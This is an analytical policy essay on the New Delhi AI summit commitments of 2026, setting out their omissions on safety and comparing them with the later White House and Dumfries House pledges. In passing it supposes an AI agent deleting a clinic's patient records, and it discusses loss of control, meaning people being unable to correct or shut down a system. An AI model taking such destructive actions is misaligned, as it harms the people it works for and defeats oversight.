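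## What the commitments leave out, and the dispute over safety

Even if India could enforce the commitments, they would cover only usage statistics and language tests. A company could keep both commitments and still release a model that helps criminals break into hospital computers.

### What the companies did not promise

The passages the OECD quotes and the ministry's announcement, as IANS reports it, include no commitment to test for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could help someone do serious harm, for example with a pathogen or a computer virus. Commitment 2 requires tests only of how well a model works in a given language and setting. A company might check whether its model can explain crop insurance in Tamil without ever checking whether it would explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium. It could run that second test in Tamil and count it towards Commitment 2, but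 the quoted wording doesn't require it to.

The companies also accepted no limit on what they develop or release. In Seoul, seven of them had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose severe risks they couldn't keep below a set level. The New Delhi commitments have no such condition, so a company that finds a serious fault while testing a model in Marathi can still release it immediately.

The commitments also leave out incident reports. Usage statistics describe typical use, so they can't replace reports of incidents, which matter because they are unusual. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, deletes a clinic's patient records. If the company's software puts that session in a rare category, the aggregation threshold removes it from the published table. If the software puts it under a common task, such as maintaining databases, it is counted as ordinary work.

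The commitments also leave out child protection. Under Commitment 1, a company could publish the share of conversations in which teenagers look for emotional support, but it doesn't have to. The commitments also don't require it to change how its chatbot treats minors.

No outsider has a right to audit the results, and Commitment 1 leaves the underlying data with the companies. A local partner may help write a language test, but the quoted wording doesn't entitle that partner to see or publish the model's score.

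The ministry's announcement does mention risk, presenting the usage data as a way of "mitigating risks associated with technological change", as quoted by Global Government Forum. Since the rest of the passage is about jobs, skills and productivity, this mainly means the risk that people lose work or lack the right training. That risk is serious, but very different from those that worried the delegates at Bletchley Park.

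### Brakel's objection

Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, objected within days of the summit. He told Nolan that people had discussed many risks "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", including child safety, national security and loss of control, but that none of them appeared in the official outcome. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down.

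The objection deserves weight because, before a release, only the developer has the model, so only the developer can test it or let someone else do so. A government with 100 million citizens using ChatGPT every week has an obvious interest in knowing that the tests took place. The summit was a rare chance to ask several leading developers for that assurance at once.

The official programme also covered these risks. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* describes an event there about monitoring the effects of AI agents. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft gave one of the keynotes, and Owen Larter of Google DeepMind sat on the panel. Both companies joined the commitments, which don't mention agents.

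The organisers also had a template available in "if-then" commitments, and could have added one to the New Delhi text in a single sentence. In such a commitment, a developer promises in advance that if a model shows a certain ability, such as finding new flaws in widely used software, the company will take a certain precaution before releasing it. Brookings notes that the latest International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented in New Delhi, discusses these commitments.

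Brakel's complaint holds for what the companies promised, but it is too sweeping about the summit as a whole. The summit's twelve official outcomes include a paper on child safety, and the declaration calls secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational". No company took on a duty under either document.

### Goodwill and market access

Criticism from India has focused more on who benefits from AI than on catastrophe. Before the summit, Jibu Elias complained about the concentration of power over frontier AI. An essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues calls for attention to questions that arise before a dataset exists: who produces the language, who digitises it and who takes part in creating the data. It disputes the popular idea that AI leaves people out because datasets are incomplete and that better datasets will fix this. It recommends investing in the communities and language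 resources that make good datasets possible.

The essay exposes a limit of Commitment 2, though the commitment is not its target. Testing a model in Santali would not give Santali speakers more digitised books or more say in what the model learned.

Another objection is that the companies gained goodwill and access to a huge market in return for work they were already doing. Much of that work did predate the announcement. During the same week, OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of Tata Consultancy Services' data-centre business, and Google announced two $30 million funds, one for AI in government and one for AI in science. Microsoft said it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. Companies with plans like these stood to benefit from even a brief appearance on stage with the prime minister.

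Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Nolan that anyone who saw only the photo opportunities would think the summit was about "Silicon Valley's Impact in India". Elsewhere at the event, he had found real demand for open-source AI that countries could control themselves. The commitments do nothing to meet that demand, since they leave both the models and the usage data with the companies.

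Defenders usually argue that a company's motives matter less than what it publishes. A labour ministry can use OpenAI's country figures whether the company released them out of duty or to win customers. Commercial interest may even make a promise last longer, because a company with millions of Hindi-speaking users will keep testing in Hindi long after the summit.

That defence works well for Hindi but badly for Santali, which has few paying customers. Companies have little reason of their own to test in such languages, so a firm promise would have made the most difference there. The commercial objection, that the companies gave up very little, is therefore correct, but it doesn't make the statistics and tests they do publish less useful.

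### The case for a narrow promise

Stuart Russell, who has warned about the dangers of AI for years, was more positive about the commitments than Brakel. "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign," he told Nolan. He hoped that binding international agreements would follow.

The law that California passed after Seoul is some precedent for such a process. However, a law that grew directly out of the New Delhi commitments would make companies disclose usage data and test in more languages, which would be welcome, but it would not deal with loss of control. Russell's hope therefore depends on later summits adding new subjects.

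A different defence is that most countries need evidence on jobs and languages. Singh and colleagues argue that getting AI to people who lack it is a legitimate aim for international cooperation and should not have to wait for governments to settle the questions of safety. Brookings attributes the change of emphasis to a widespread wish to share in AI and a fear that cost, regulation or poorly suited systems will shut countries out.

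This is a good argument that safety advocates sometimes underrate. A labour minister in Nairobi can do almost nothing about the training of a dangerous model in California, but she can redesign an apprenticeship scheme if she knows which tasks clerks hand to chatbots. Winning the language promise was also "no easy feat", according to the Tech Policy Press article, so the companies did not think it up as an easy alternative to safety.

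Defenders can add that foreign signatories such as Google and OpenAI had already made safety promises in Seoul, which the New Delhi commitments did not cancel, and that the 2026 text fills a gap left by the 2024 one. This argument does not apply to Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, which had not signed in Seoul, though their models are much less capable and so pose less severe risks.

The weakest defence is that a narrow pledge attracts wider support. The Seoul commitments asked for far more and attracted twenty companies, while New Delhi has eleven known signatories, or thirteen by the count of Singh and colleagues. Singh and colleagues name only five of the thirteen, including Amazon, which otherwise appears only on The Asia Group's list. The known foreign signatories had already accepted the Seoul text, so India did not need to leave out safety to get a pledge from them.

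### From "AI safety" to "impact"

The omissions match a decline in references to "AI safety" in the summits' closing declarations. One of the Carnegie India essays counts 15 at Bletchley Park, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi, where the text refers to secure and trusted AI instead.

Endorsements rose as references to safety fell, but the early summits don't show that safety had been keeping countries away. Attendance explains the early totals at least as well as the wording does. All 28 countries that took part at Bletchley Park agreed to its declaration, including the United States, China and India. Only ten countries and the European Union endorsed the Seoul text, but that was a statement by the participants in a small leaders' session.

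Britain refused to endorse the Paris statement partly because the text did not do enough about AI and national security, but a year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't use the word "safety". The new emphasis on security may have suited the British government, which had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit.

Safety and security overlap, but security mostly concerns attackers, such as someone who steals a model or uses one to break into a bank. Safety also covers unintended harm, such as an agent wiping a clinic's records while following an ordinary instruction. A government that replaces "safety" with "security" throughout its policy may pay less attention to accidents.

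Word counts exaggerate the change, though. Brookings found that safety "still played a part" in New Delhi, where civil society groups held discussions on evaluation and governance. Much of the discussion was about new models outgrowing existing tests faster than researchers can write better ones. The summit's working group on safe and trusted AI also proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of resources for testing and deploying AI in the Global South. The commons is still a proposal, but it could one day include tests for dangerous capabilities in the languages that Commitment 2 is meant to help.

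Singh and colleagues are right that the earlier summits gave too little attention to people whom AI doesn't serve well, but the companies could have made the two new promises and still renewed their Seoul promises in one paragraph. The summits had been the main occasion on which developers made safety promises to many governments together, and that practice lapsed at New Delhi.

The essays also predict that the new direction will be hard to reverse when the summits move to Geneva. That looked more likely in April 2026, when Carnegie India published the essays, than it does now. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate a global agreement on AI, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Governments may therefore take up severe risks again, though perhaps outside this series of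 summits.

### What Washington ruled out

Kratsios rejected global AI governance, and with the United States opposed, no agreement at New Delhi could have given an international body the power to inspect American laboratories or stop a release. If India had proposed such powers, the United States would probably have withheld its endorsement from the summit.

Kratsios also offered American chips, cloud services and models in return, and urged other countries to build their own "sovereign" AI on them. Washington announced a plan to include partner countries' leading AI firms in its export packages. On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of computer chips. India was tightening its ties with Washington, so it had good reason not to press American companies for promises the US government might resent.

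India's own priorities probably explain the absence of a voluntary promise to test for dangerous capabilities at least as much as the American position does, since Indian policy puts innovation ahead of restraint. Kratsios objected to international control, which such a promise would not have created, and in the same speech he called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity". Events in Washington seven months later make this reading more convincing.

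### Two later pledges

In September 2026, President Donald Trump met the heads of leading AI companies, and six of the companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, traces the pressure for the commitment partly to many AI cybersecurity incidents. One of these, a breach at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, led to a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI. Several developers had also called for slower frontier development.

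The companies agreed to controls that monitor what their models can do and whether those models behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. They also accepted outside evaluation and an independent board-level committee to review internal progress reports. Trump called the deal "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it.

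The White House has since added deadlines. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies must have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026. The internal controls and the review committees are due by 31 January 2027. Nobody has announced a penalty for missing either deadline.

King Charles III began the other initiative, also in September, by inviting AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland. Confidential talks followed and produced the ten Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December. The organisers' announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026), describes them as a way to frame human values and limits, and states that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Some reports call the companies signatories, but the foundation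 calls them participants, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, notes that the five-page text has no list of signatories.

| | New Delhi commitments | White House Joint Commitment | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 19 February 2026 | September 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
| Companies | Eleven known signatories | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | No signatories; participants included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI |
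| Subject | How people use AI; languages and cultures | Control and security of frontier models | Values for human-centred AI |
| Required actions | Publish usage statistics; test in several languages with local partners | Set up safety teams, internal controls, outside evaluation and a board-level committee | None with a date or measure |
| Checks | None; companies can report through the OECD's questionnaire | Outside evaluators and the committee; no known penalty | None |

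### Which gaps the later pledges fill

The White House accord does the most to fill the gap on dangerous capabilities, because it requires developers to monitor what their models can do and let outsiders evaluate them. But of New Delhi's known signatories, it covers only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and not Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere or the four Indian companies.

Its outside evaluators come closer to an audit than anything in the New Delhi text. But they will examine safety, not whether a company has counted its Indian conversations correctly or chosen an easy Hindi test. The committee will read internal reports, and neither Duball nor LaCasse mentions any duty to publish them, so a ministry in New Delhi could learn that an evaluation took place without learning the result.

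Public incident reports and an agreed point at which a developer must stop are still missing. The Dumfries text calls prudence at the frontier "common sense", which leaves each company to decide what is prudent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said after the White House meeting that ways of addressing the risks were still under discussion.

Only the Dumfries text addresses child protection. It calls for special protection of children and vulnerable adults from manipulation, according to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), which draws on a Politico report. The Dumfries text also supports a right to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most serious decisions about health, justice, education or security. These provisions are more specific than the ten headings suggest, but a parent who cited them to a company could not use them to force it to act.

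The principles and Commitment 1 both address work. The principles call for AI to create good jobs and protect the entry-level jobs where young people start out. Usage statistics could help show which of those entry-level jobs involve tasks that people now give to AI.

People disagree about whether the White House accord will lead to law, much as they do about the New Delhi commitments. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that "this is a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the broadcaster NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

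Pascal's doubts also apply to Russell's hopeful view of New Delhi. A voluntary pledge can be a step towards a law, but it can also give a government an excuse not to pass one. Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI, and for now the accord serves in its place. Russell sounded less patient in December. He welcomed the Dumfries principles but, according to Thesis9, told the BBC that companies could not keep acting as though they alone decided what happens. He also criticised governments for offering incentives to attract AI firms while those firms warned about their own products.

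Neither later pledge appears to include a commitment to test in more than one language. An evaluator working under the White House accord could examine a model only in English, even though safeguards are often a little weaker in other languages. Without a new treaty or a change in the American position, India could ask the four companies that joined both pledges to have their outside evaluators repeat the safety tests in Hindi, Telugu and Santali.
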